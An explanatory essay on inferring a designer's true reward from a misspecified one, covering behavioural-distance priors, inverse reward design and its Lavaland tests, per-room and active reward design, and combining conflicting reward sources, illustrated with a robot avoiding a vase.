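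Sumers and colleagues found that this model predicted what people did in an online experiment, and that a learner who reasoned about how the guide chose a message could recover the guide's reward function. Picking mushrooms is very different from designing rewards, but the result supports the view that errors in specified rewards aren't random noise. If Alice was thinking about one trip across one room, her numbers are probably good for that trip and much less reliable for others.

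### Measuring closeness by behaviour

The Gaussian also has the faults of the straight-line distance. Suppose Alice had specified (20, −2, 0), which is equivalent to her actual reward. The robot would then give up the shortcut at a vase weight of −2 instead of −1. With σ = 1 and β still 1, she would have to spare the vase 17 times instead of 4 before the robot gave up the shortcut, just because she chose larger numbers.

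An obvious fix is to replace the distance between the weights with one that ignores such differences. The prior density becomes proportional to

exp(−d² / (2s²))

where d is a behavioural distance from the specified reward, such as EPIC, and s controls how quickly the prior falls off. What follows is an illustration, not a published method. The table compares it with the Gaussian, using the EPIC distances for Alice's room and giving each density relative to its peak.

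| Candidate true weights | Gaussian on weights, σ = 3 | EPIC, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (20, −2, 0) | 0.004 | 1 |
| (10, −1, −1.5) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| (10, −1, −5) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| (10, −1, −50) | Almost 0 | 0.01 |

Under the Gaussian prior, the harmless doubling is much less likely than the error that breaks Alice's vase. The behavioural prior corrects this. With s = 0.2, a single choice to spare the vase is also enough to change the robot's route, whether Alice wrote her weights as (10, −1, 0) or (20, −2, 0).

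The density of this prior adds up to infinity over all possible weights. However negative the vase weight gets, the reward's EPIC distance from the specified reward never exceeds about 0.66, so the density levels off instead of falling to zero. Scaling causes the same problem, because every positive multiple of a reward has the same density. The designer could fix the overall size of the weights and put a separate prior on their scale. The robot still needs the scale because the Boltzmann-rational model depends on it.

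Lazzati and Metelli's priors, which gave every deterministic policy the same probability, have a more general form. In it, the designer chooses a probability for each policy, and the prior spreads that probability over the rewards that make the policy optimal. They don't use this to centre a prior on a specified reward, but a designer could, for example by making each policy's probability proportional to exp(specified return). The robot would then give probability 0.73 to Alice's true reward favouring the shortcut, 0.27 to it favouring the way round and 0.002 to it favouring staying put. This prior still favours doing the task and leaves room for doubt about the vase. However, doubling the specified reward would lower the 0.27 to 0.12 unless the designer fixed the reward's scale first.

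*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a set of rewards instead of a prior. The set contains every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the specified one, measured on a reference policy's behaviour, and the agent plans for the worst of them. If some true rewards are available, the designer can estimate the correlation from a sample. As with EPIC, the correlation can't reflect the vase weight unless the sample includes some broken vases.

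Defining a behavioural distance also requires choosing the environments in which to compare behaviour. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that a robot that will move to a new environment needs a distribution that includes the true reward, not just rewards that lead to the right behaviour in the environment where it learned.

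The choice of rooms can change what we should infer from Alice's zero weight on vases. If she was thinking only of rooms without vases, the vase weight makes no difference to behaviour in them, so all rewards that differ from her specified reward only in that weight are at distance zero from it. The prior is then flat over the vase weight, and her zero is no evidence that she doesn't care about vases. Inverse reward design starts from the same observation.

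## The specified reward as evidence about the true one

In *inverse reward design* (IRD), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, judged by their own true reward, in the *training environment*, the setting they had in mind at the time. How much we can infer from Alice's zero about her true reward for vases therefore depends on the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

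People interpret speech in a similar way. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, if there had been vases around and Alice had minded losing them, she would probably have written a different reward.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and hires roboticists to adjust a reward function until the robot behaves well there. The robot then moves into real homes. Inverse reward design (IRD) infers what the roboticists might have wanted from the reward function they settled on.

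*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to learn from specified rewards, despite their unreliability, and not only from orders or demonstrations. Suppose a robot has three options with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third option is best if the two feature weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle option better than both others, so a robot that acts on inferred weights has no reason to obey an order to take it. People easily give such orders when the controls are complicated, such as the motors of a seven-jointed arm. A specified reward avoids this problem because the behaviour it produces is always the best for at least one reward function, the specified one.

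### The probability of writing a reward

IRD reuses the Boltzmann-rational formula, except that the person now chooses a reward function instead of a route:

P(specified reward | true reward) = exp(β × J) / Z(true reward)

J is the average true return of the behaviour that the specified reward produces in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z is the sum of exp(β × J) over all reward functions the designer could have written.

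Suppose Alice wrote her reward for the room with the vase on the short route. For simplicity, assume she could give vases a weight of either 0 or −5, that β is 1, and that the robot always takes the best route. The robot then goes through the vase if she writes 0 and around it if she writes −5.

If her true weight is 0, these routes have true returns of 6 and 5, so she writes 0 with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵), about 0.73. If her true weight is −5, the returns are 1 and 5, and she writes 0 with probability 0.018. A robot that gave −5 a prior probability of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.003 after reading her zero, because a zero written when there was a vase in the way is strong evidence that she doesn't care.

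### The sum over rewards she might have written

Z makes IRD hard to compute. It is a sum that can have a term for every possible reward function, and each term requires the robot to plan in the training environment. The sum also has to be recomputed for each candidate true reward. Random walks such as PolicyWalk don't avoid this, because they cancel only the constant in Bayes' rule, which is the same for every candidate.

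Leaving out Z would favour rewards that make all behaviour look valuable. Ramachandran and Amir's constant denominator had this flaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when Z is included, adding a constant to a feature's total on every route does not change the posterior.

The result also depends on the robot's list of rewards the designer might have written. Suppose Alice writes −5. If the only other number on the list is 0, the probability that her true weight is −5 rises from 0.10 to 0.29. If the list contains 0 and every whole number from −2 to −10, the probability rises only to 0.13. Nine of those ten numbers send the robot round the vase, so even a designer who didn't care about vases would quite often pick one of them.

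Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first draws a random sample of reward functions, finds the behaviour each one produces in the training environment and stores its feature totals. The robot can then estimate Z for any candidate true reward from these stored totals:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w·φ(w)) + sum of exp(β × w·φᵢ) over the sample

Here w is the list of candidate weights, φᵢ holds the feature totals from the i-th sampled reward, and w·φᵢ is the return of that behaviour under w. The first term adds the behaviour that w would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including this term helped, probably because a small sample can easily miss the best behaviour for w, which would make Z too small and w look too likely.

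The second approximation replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over routes:

P(specified reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ) / (sum of exp(w·φ) over all routes)^β

φ without a subscript stands for the feature totals that the specified reward produces in the numerator, and for those of each route in the sum. This is the formula for learning from demonstrations. The robot works out what the specified reward would make it do in the training environment, pretends that it saw a person do that β times, and infers the true reward from these imagined demonstrations. If β is 3 and Alice writes 0 for the room with the vase, the robot reasons as if it had watched her walk through a vase three times. A larger β means more imagined demonstrations, and so more trust in the designer.

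This version doesn't depend on the list of numbers. When Alice writes −5 and β is 1, it gives 0.29 for either list, because the room still has two routes. Like the model of Alice's own walks, it does depend on which routes the robot counts.

### A room without vases

Now suppose that Alice wrote her reward for a room with no vases. The robot would have broken none whatever reward she wrote, so the vase weight multiplies zero in J and in every term of Z. The likelihood is therefore the same for every possible vase weight, and if the prior treats the vase weight as independent of the other weights, the posterior on it equals the prior. The same would be true if Alice had written −5 or +100 for vases.

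A centred prior, by contrast, pulls the vase weight towards Alice's zero no matter where she wrote it. The table compares the methods. The last three rows start from the previous section's prior, under which the vase weight has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3. IRD again assumes that Alice could write 0 or −5 and that β is 1.

| How the robot treats Alice's zero | Where she wrote it | Mean vase weight | Probability that the weight is below −1 |
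|---|---|---|---|
| As the centre of the prior, σ = 1 | Anywhere | 0 | 0.16 |
| As a measurement with an error of 3 | Anywhere | −1.5 | 0.59 |
| IRD | A room with a vase on the short route | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| IRD | A room without vases | −3.0 | 0.75 |

In the original room, the robot should go round the vase if the mean is below −1. Under IRD, the robot takes opposite routes depending on where Alice wrote the zero, which seems right.

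IRD can narrow down the vase weight only if that weight could have changed the robot's behaviour, which the presence of a vase doesn't guarantee. If the vase stood in a far corner, weights of 0 and −5 would have produced the same route, so IRD can't distinguish between them. It could rule out a large positive weight, which would have sent the robot to the corner to break the vase.

The estimate for vases can also depend on evidence about other objects, unless the prior treats them as independent. If the room contained bowls and the prior links bowls to vases, as a Gaussian process can, what we learn about bowls from Alice's reward will also change the estimate for vases.

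IRD doesn't by itself make the robot careful. If the prior on the vase weight is symmetric around zero, the posterior mean after a vase-free room is still zero, and a robot that plans with the mean will take the shortcut, as it would if it took Alice's numbers literally. The robot also needs either a prior under which breakages are bad on average or a cautious planning method.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on grid maps called Lavaland. A robot has to reach a target quickly, avoid lava and stay off grass where it can. The designer considers only a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared how often a robot that took the specified reward literally and robots that used either version of IRD touched lava, measured as a share of runs. The IRD robots planned for the worst case among rewards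 sampled from the posterior.

The first version of the test is about side effects and closely matches Alice's problem. The robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the lava weight makes no difference on the training map. The posterior therefore includes very negative lava weights, so the cautious robot goes around the lava.

In the second version, a faulty indicator can mislead the robot. The robot has two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree on the training map, so a reward that put all its weight on either one would have worked equally well there. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as target and the other reads it as grass. A literal robot may head for the lava if the specified reward relies on the wrong sensor. The IRD robot is unsure which sensor Alice's reward should have relied on, so it goes to the target that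 both sensors identify.

In both versions, the IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot. The paper shows the rates in a bar chart. The lecture slides for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, 2017) report early results, with rates from 1% to 68% across the robots and tests. For comparison, a robot that ignored lava would touch it about 40% of the time on a ten-square path if each square had an independent 5% chance of being lava.

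The harder versions have no lava feature. The robot instead receives 50 measurements for each square, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer values the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and has forgotten that lava exists.

A robot can be wary of lava without having any concept of it. Suppose there were only two measurements, brightness and heat, and all the terrain in training was cold. The weight on heat would then have made no difference to the robot's behaviour, so the posterior would include rewards that strongly penalise heat. When the robot meets a hot square, some of its possible rewards penalise the square heavily and others don't, so a cautious planner avoids it. The same happens with the 50 measurements, because lava differs from the familiar terrains in directions where the training map did not constrain the reward.

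The researchers turned the designer's values into a reward in two ways. First, they fitted a linear function to the raw measurements of 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. IRD then avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. Second, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the values to the labels. This was much harder for every method. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, and the literal robot would then walk to it. IRD also did worse, because it learned from behaviour planned on classified terrain, which a linear reward over raw measurements has trouble reproducing.

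This is good evidence that the inference finds the gaps in a specified reward, but weaker evidence that people should deploy such a robot. The score counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also picked their planner after comparing several on the two simple versions. No person wrote any of the rewards, and in the simple versions the researchers drew them at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

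### One reward for each room

IRD takes the designer's finished reward as given, and finishing one can be tedious. A change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and leave it to the robot to reconcile them. The posterior is proportional to

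P(true reward) × P(reward 1 | true reward, room 1) × … × P(reward N | true reward, room N)

Suppose going round the vase takes one extra step in one room and eight in another. In the first room, Alice writes −20 for the vase and sees the robot go round it, as she wanted. In the second, she writes −1 and the robot goes through the vase, which she accepts. The average of her two numbers, −10.5, would send the robot on the eight-step detour. IRD uses only the behaviour each number produced. The behaviour in the first room suggests a weight below −1, and the behaviour in the second suggests a weight above −8. If β is 1 and the robot uses the sum over routes, the likelihood peaks halfway between these, at −4.5, close to her true weight of −5.

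Ratner and colleagues tested this with people. In one study, 30 online participants set reward weights for five grid maps using sliders, either one map at a time or for all five together. In another, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. The researchers then measured regret in new environments. Averaged over the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% easier.

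Part of this advantage might come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the rewards people had designed for all the maps at once. This reduced regret in the grid study, but designing a reward for each map separately still did significantly better. So both the inference and the separate design seem to help, even though the robots in these studies planned with the mean reward and were not more cautious when uncertain.

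Three follow-up experiments with 80 people each tested when separate design helps. On average, it took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, a smaller advantage than in the main studies. It worked best when each map contained three or four of the five relevant terrain types. With only two types per map, both methods were easy, and with all five, designing for one map took as much thought as designing for all of them. The time saving was clear with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

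Rewards were also harder to design for maps where few of them produced the desired path, but these maps led to lower regret. If almost any weights produce that path, the designer finishes quickly but the robot learns little about what the designer wants.

The participants saw the path they were supposed to produce. This made the comparison fair, but the studies therefore tested how well people can turn a known goal into numbers. Alice, by contrast, forgot part of the goal. Separate design helps with that only if one of her rooms contains a vase in an awkward place and she notices what the robot does to it.

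### Asking the designer to compare rewards

A finished reward mostly reveals what the designer considers best in the training environment, and little about how they would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice starts with a penalty on price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, which she would pay $3 to avoid. When the program later chooses from different flights, it buys a cheaper overnight one.

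In their method, she therefore chooses between reward functions she wouldn't have written herself. For example, the program offers her two that ignore stops. With one it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the second shows that she dislikes overnight flights. After each answer the program updates its belief with IRD. Z is now easy to compute, because the sum covers only the few rewards on offer.

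The method chooses the question with the largest expected *information gain*, which is

(uncertainty about her answer) − (average uncertainty about her answer if the true reward were known)

Without the subtraction, the robot would ask the question whose answer it could least predict, even if the answer told it nothing about Alice's true weight. Suppose it gives a vase weight of −5 a probability of 0.1 and offers Alice a choice between the weights 0 and −5. In a room with a vase on the short route, its uncertainty about her answer is 0.93 bits, of which 0.77 would remain if it knew her true weight, so it expects to learn about 0.16 bits from asking. In a room without vases, the two rewards produce the same behaviour, so she is equally likely to choose either. The uncertainty rises to one bit, but all of it would remain if the robot knew her true weight, so it would learn nothing from asking.

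Some questions offer a short list of complete reward functions. Others fix most of the weights and let the designer adjust one to three of them with a slider. The second kind should be easier to answer.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They measured regret in 100 new environments while asking up to 20 questions. Small questions did worse than ordinary IRD at first, since a designer who can choose from all possible rewards reveals more per answer. But even random small questions overtook it after as few as five answers, and carefully chosen ones did better than random ones. Building each question greedily, one reward at a time, worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

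A program generated all the answers, using the same formula and β as the inference. The experiments therefore show that the questions are informative if the model of the designer is right, but not how well people would answer them. The experiments also assume that people answer long lists as reliably as short ones, which seems unlikely.

Asking about rewards can't reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the algorithm design the environments too. Alice's robot would then ask her what it should do in an imaginary room with a vase in the way. This is probably the most direct solution, but it works only if someone has given the robot a concept of vases.

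### When the model of the designer is wrong

All these methods assume that the robot knows the training environment, and in Alice's case the result depends heavily on this. There was a vase in the room when she asked the robot to go to the door, but she wasn't thinking about it. If the robot takes that room as her training environment, it concludes that her zero was deliberate, and the probability of −5 falls from 0.10 to 0.003. If it assumes that she had a room without vases in mind, the probability stays at 0.10. The assumption that the robot knows the training environment suits the roboticists in the warehouse, who watch what the robot does and correct it, much better than it suits someone giving a quick instruction, whose training environment is whatever they happened to imagine.

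The assumption is becoming more realistic in one respect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* surveys methods in which a language model writes and revises the reward, often with access to the environment's source code. The training environment is then recorded, and so are the rejected rewards, which could serve as further evidence, as answers to Mindermann and colleagues' questions do. Some of these methods select rewards by how well the trained policies score, which is close to IRD's assumption about designers, although the score's value depends on the quality of the benchmark.

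A reward that a designer tuned by trial and error also depends on how the robot learns. *RDA* (2026) makes the learning algorithm part of the reward design problem, and defines the best reward as the one that leads that algorithm to the highest-scoring policy. Such a reward may contain bonuses that only help a particular algorithm learn. IRD can account for these bonuses if the robot knows which algorithm the designer was using, because the likelihood depends only on the behaviour the reward produces. A robot that assumes a perfect planner could mistake a training aid for something the designer wants.

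*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the specified reward is independent of the agent's environment once the true reward is known. This is reasonable if Alice knew nothing about where the robot would work. But it rules out her having adjusted her numbers to suit a particular room, and IRD relies on such adjustments for information about the true reward.

IRD also assumes that the designer can predict, at least roughly, what the robot will do with a reward. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecified rewards to users' wrong beliefs about the machine and their limited ability to work out the consequences of what they write. Suppose Alice thinks the robot is too wide to fit through the gap where the vase stands. Her zero seems harmless to her because she expects the robot to go round. Under IRD, the zero would count as permission to break the vase.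 The paper uses possible causes like this to choose better questions for the user, which seems a sensible addition to IRD.

The error model also implicitly treats errors as independent, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, and Ratner and colleagues rely on this when they multiply the likelihoods from different rooms. Suppose Alice writes zero for vases in two rooms where a vase stands on the short route. Under the earlier assumptions, the first zero lowers the probability of −5 from 0.10 to about 1 in 370, and the second lowers it to about 1 in 15,000. But if she left vases out both times because she never thinks about them, the second zero should barely lower it further. When errors are correlated, more rooms can make the robot more confident without making it more accurate. A lower β would reduce this overconfidence, but it would also weaken the evidence from the weights she considered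 carefully.

The next assumption is that the true reward is linear in the features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calls this a common simplification that keeps inference tractable. In one experiment, Mindermann and colleagues gave the simulated designer a quadratic reward, in which features could matter in combination. A robot that assumed a linear reward became confident but still had high regret in new environments, while one that allowed for quadratic rewards did well, even though it asked only about linear ones. So designers can keep writing simple rewards as long as the robot considers that the true reward may be more complicated.

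This is a special case of the last assumption, that the prior gives some probability to the true reward or to something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing Lavaland's terrain by its red, green and blue values. Probably no linear function of those three values rates all the terrains correctly, so no amount of evidence would lead the robot to the right reward. Likewise, if the robot in Alice's room has no feature for vases and none of its measurements distinguish a vase from the floor, no amount of evidence will lead it to the right reward, and the posterior will not show that anything is missing.

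## When the specified reward conflicts with other evidence

Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always picks cake. A machine that learns from what people say may be confident she prefers toast, while one that learns from what people choose may be just as confident she prefers cake. At least one of them has a wrong model of her. Perhaps she says "toast" to impress her friends, or she is trying to eat healthily and picks cake in moments of weakness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this example to ask what a machine should believe when two sources of evidence disagree and it can't tell which one is misleading.

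The usual method is to multiply the likelihoods. Suppose Alice's favourite could be toast, cake or pasta, and the machine starts with equal probabilities.

| Alice's favourite | Probability that she says "toast" | Probability that she keeps picking cake | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.58 |

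The machine concludes that Alice probably likes pasta best, although neither her words nor her choices suggest it. This happens because each model gives almost no probability to the option the other ranks highest, while both give pasta a low but not negligible probability. If both models were right, the conclusion would be correct. But if people who prefer cake say "toast" 10% of the time, not 0.1%, correcting that one figure raises the probability of cake to 0.96. The same correction to the other model would give 0.96 for toast.

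More evidence doesn't resolve the conflict either. If each slice of cake counts as three-to-one evidence for cake, five slices outweigh a statement that counts as hundred-to-one evidence for toast, whichever model is wrong.

### Choosing a flight

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give a second example, in which the rewards themselves have numerical weights. An assistant program has to book Alice a flight. She said she wanted the shortest one, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she usually took cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

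| Flight | Return under (−1, −9) | Return under (−9, −1) | Return under the average, (−5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

The two rewards favor the cheapest and the most expensive flights, and their average favors the $2 flight. That flight is a sensible compromise only if Alice values an hour at between $0.25 and $1.33. If an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3 to her, she should take the $6 flight. The two sources imply values of 11 cents and $9 an hour, so any of the four flights could be best, and the program should probably ask her.

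A program that treats both sets of weights as noisy readings of her true weights, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, will calculate little benefit from asking. Its posterior is centred on (−5, −5) with a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, the same spread as if the two sources had agreed perfectly. It gives the $2 flight a probability of about 0.92 of being the best and the $6 flight almost all the rest. Both of the original rewards are more than five standard deviations from the centre in each weight, so the program has practically ruled them out.

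### Four properties that conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the machine to retreat to a broader distribution when its sources conflict. They assume that it has to act before it knows the true reward but can learn more later. A household robot shouldn't have to find out how Alice wants her walls painted before it bakes a cake, but it also shouldn't do anything that would be hard to undo if it turns out to be wrong about her. They ask for four properties:

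- *Mixed weights.* If errors affect each feature separately, the true reward may take some weights from one source and some from the other. The distribution should include every such mixture. For the flights, this adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9).
- *Intermediate trade-offs.* It should include rewards that value an hour at anything between 11 cents and $9.
- *Agreement.* Where both rewards lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should favour that behaviour. In the strong version, this applies to each feature separately, even if the rewards disagree about other features.
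- *Balance.* The behaviours that the two rewards lead to should be about equally likely, so that the reward with the larger numbers doesn't win by default.

Mixed weights and strong agreement can require opposite actions. Suppose one source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. Pasta isn't the best dish under either source, so strong agreement requires the robot to rule it out. But a mixture can take the zero for cake from one source and the zero for toast from the other, which makes pasta the best dish, so mixed weights require the robot to keep it as an option. The right choice between them depends on whether the sources are more likely to be wrong about single weights or about which dish is best, and the rewards don't contain that information.

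### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their main proposal, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), looks for compromises between behaviours instead of between weights. It borrows the assumption behind inverse reward design, that a specified reward produces good behaviour in the environment it was written for, and supposes that each input reward does this for some task. To draw one reward function from the combined distribution, the machine takes three steps:

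1. It draws a number b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. Each one comes from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the second.
3. It finds the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one noisily rational person had produced all of it.

Repeating this gives a sample of reward functions. The third step infers a reward whose feature expectations match those of the trajectories. If b is 0.3, an agent that follows the inferred reward therefore collects 0.3 times the feature totals it would collect under the first reward, plus 0.7 times those under the second. If both rewards lead to the same total for some feature, every reward in the sample does too, which is the strong version of agreement.

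This also limits how badly the robot can do. True return is linear in the features, so the true return from following a sampled reward is b times the true return from following the first input plus (1 − b) times that from following the second. It can't be lower than the worse of the two. Averaging the weights doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the $2 flight is the only one with a stopover, and Alice's true weights are −5 per dollar, −5 per hour and −20 per stopover. The average reward gives stopovers no weight, so the robot books the $2 flight, for a true return of −55. Following either input would have given −50, and so would following any reward from MIRD.

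But MIRD achieves only −50 here. If Alice didn't mind stopovers, averaging would get −35 and MIRD would still get −50, because it only mixes the cheapest flight with the fastest.

The rewards it infers can also be strange. No reward that penalizes both cost and time could lead someone to alternate between the two extremes and skip the flights in between. If b is 0.5 and the simulated agents follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the single reward that best explains the choices gives Alice about +2.3 for every dollar and +2.3 for every hour. This reward reproduces the mixture among these four flights, but among other flights, an agent following it would book whichever wasted the most money and time.

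The guarantee also applies only to a robot that follows a single sampled reward. When b is 0 or 1, MIRD recovers the original weights, and a robot that plans with the mean of those two samples again uses the weights (−5, −5) and makes the stopover.

MIRD-IF, a variant with independent features, simulates agents that pursue all the mixed rewards as well as the two inputs. In the flight example, agents with the mixtures (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) both choose the $2 flight, so it now appears among the trajectories. The variant satisfies mixed weights, intermediate trade-offs and balance, but keeps only a weak form of agreement, which applies when every mixed reward leads to the same behaviour. It can also take a lot of computation, since two rewards that differ on 20 features have about a million mixtures. Even plain MIRD has to solve a full inference problem for each reward it draws, which Krasheninnikov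 and colleagues say could be prohibitive in realistic environments.

### The cooking experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of combining rewards in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or into dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't reverse any of these steps. It chooses the action with the highest

expected return − λ × expected loss of options

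The second term measures how much worse the robot could do after acting than after waiting, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible, and λ sets the weight of this term. The robot can therefore start a plan and stop just before a step that would rule out something Alice might want.

The first test used the inputs above, with a weight of 3 for cake or toast and 1 for pasta. In the second, both inputs favoured cake. One was a specified weight of 1, and the other was about 0.1, which the robot had inferred from finding a cake in the kitchen.

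| Method | Inputs disagree about cake and toast | Both inputs favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Gaussian | Keeps the flour | Doesn't make cake |
| Weighted averages of the inputs | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| Weighted averages of the mixed rewards | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| Mixed rewards, all equally likely | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
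| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

Whether keeping the flour or making dough is correct depends on which property matters more. The Gaussian method fails more clearly in the second test. Its posterior for the cake weight has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the probability that Alice dislikes cake is about 0.22, even though both sources indicate that she likes it. The robot then doesn't make the cake, in case she dislikes it. A smaller standard deviation would fix this but make the method fail the first test, because the robot would become almost certain that pasta is never the best dish. No single setting works for both tests, because the Gaussian's spread doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are.

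A third test examined whether each method could balance two rewards of unequal weight. One input gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The robot was supposed to make dough and then stop. Adding the rewards always led to toast. The toast reward overrode the cake reward least often under MIRD and MIRD-IF, though the robot sometimes did nothing, because the inference can attribute toast-making to a dislike of dough. MIRD did better than MIRD-IF here. Of the four mixtures of the toast and cake weights, two favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither, so mixing the weights tilts the result toward toast.

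These tests show that the methods behave as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about which method to use, because the researchers designed each test around one property and never scored the robot against a true reward. The researchers also didn't test whether the distributions help a machine decide what to ask, which is the main use for intermediate trade-offs.

### Judging by what might happen next

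MIRD takes two finished rewards as input and doesn't account for how either one went wrong. One common cause of error is that people judge things by their consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two cars by how well each will age. Standard methods of reward learning can mistake this expected benefit for a reward from the car itself, which the paper shows can cause severe misalignment. If Alice asks for toast because she wants to be healthy, a machine may learn that she values toast itself and keep serving it when something healthier is available.

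People's expectations also depend on what they think the machine can do. Suppose Alice compares two videos of the robot crossing her room. In one it brushes past the vase, and in the other it takes an extra step to keep clear. The vase survives in both. If she thinks the robot has a 30% chance of knocking the vase over next time, brushing past it loses 1.5 points on average, and she prefers the longer route. If she thinks the chance is 10%, it loses half a point, and she prefers the shorter one. If the machine assumes she judges only what the videos show, it has to conclude from a preference for the longer route that she likes extra steps.

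Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs change people's answers. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The two clips in each pair showed the same route, driven legally in both but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After quality checks, each group had 46 people.

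People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. So the study is decent evidence that beliefs about a machine shift stated preferences, but it doesn't show how far ordinary beliefs shift them.

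In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on artificial preferences in a grid with cliffs. They varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated judge believed it did. Correct beliefs gave the best score at three of the four noise levels. When the agent acted at random half the time, for example, it scored −7.4 if the judge knew this and −8.5 if the judge thought it never acted at random. The exception was the 10% noise level, where the agent scored 1.5 if the judge knew the true rate and 3.1 if the judge thought it never acted at random.

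### When a tiny error becomes a large one

Since no model of a person is exactly right, we need to know how much a given error in the model distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for a machine with unlimited data. A machine that assumes a perfect demonstrator has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A machine that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

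For example, suppose Alice goes round the vase only 60% of the time because she is distracted. With β = 1, the machine infers that going round is better by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.4 points, when the true gap is 4. It still learns the right route for that room, though it may get the next room wrong. But if she picks cake 70% of the time even though she would rather eat toast, her most frequent choice isn't her best one, and the guarantee fails.

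A machine that uses the Boltzmann-rational model can still rank all policies correctly if it has the wrong β, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. A wrong β mattered for a single walk round the vase, when the robot already knew the other weights. With unlimited data and every weight unknown, it only multiplies all the weights by the same number. This is harmless if the machine uses the reward on its own, but if it adds the reward to another one, a reward that is ten times too large will outweigh the other.

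Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose Alice can go straight to the door or pass through the hall first, and we add 900 to the reward for entering the hall and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it on the next step. If her discount factor is 0.90, the later 1,000 counts as 900 and the changes cancel, so her behavior can't reveal them. If it is 0.91, the later 1,000 counts as 910, and the route through the hall becomes 10 points worse. A machine that wrongly assumes 0.90 therefore can't distinguish the original reward from the changed one, even though for Alice they differ by as much as the door is worth.

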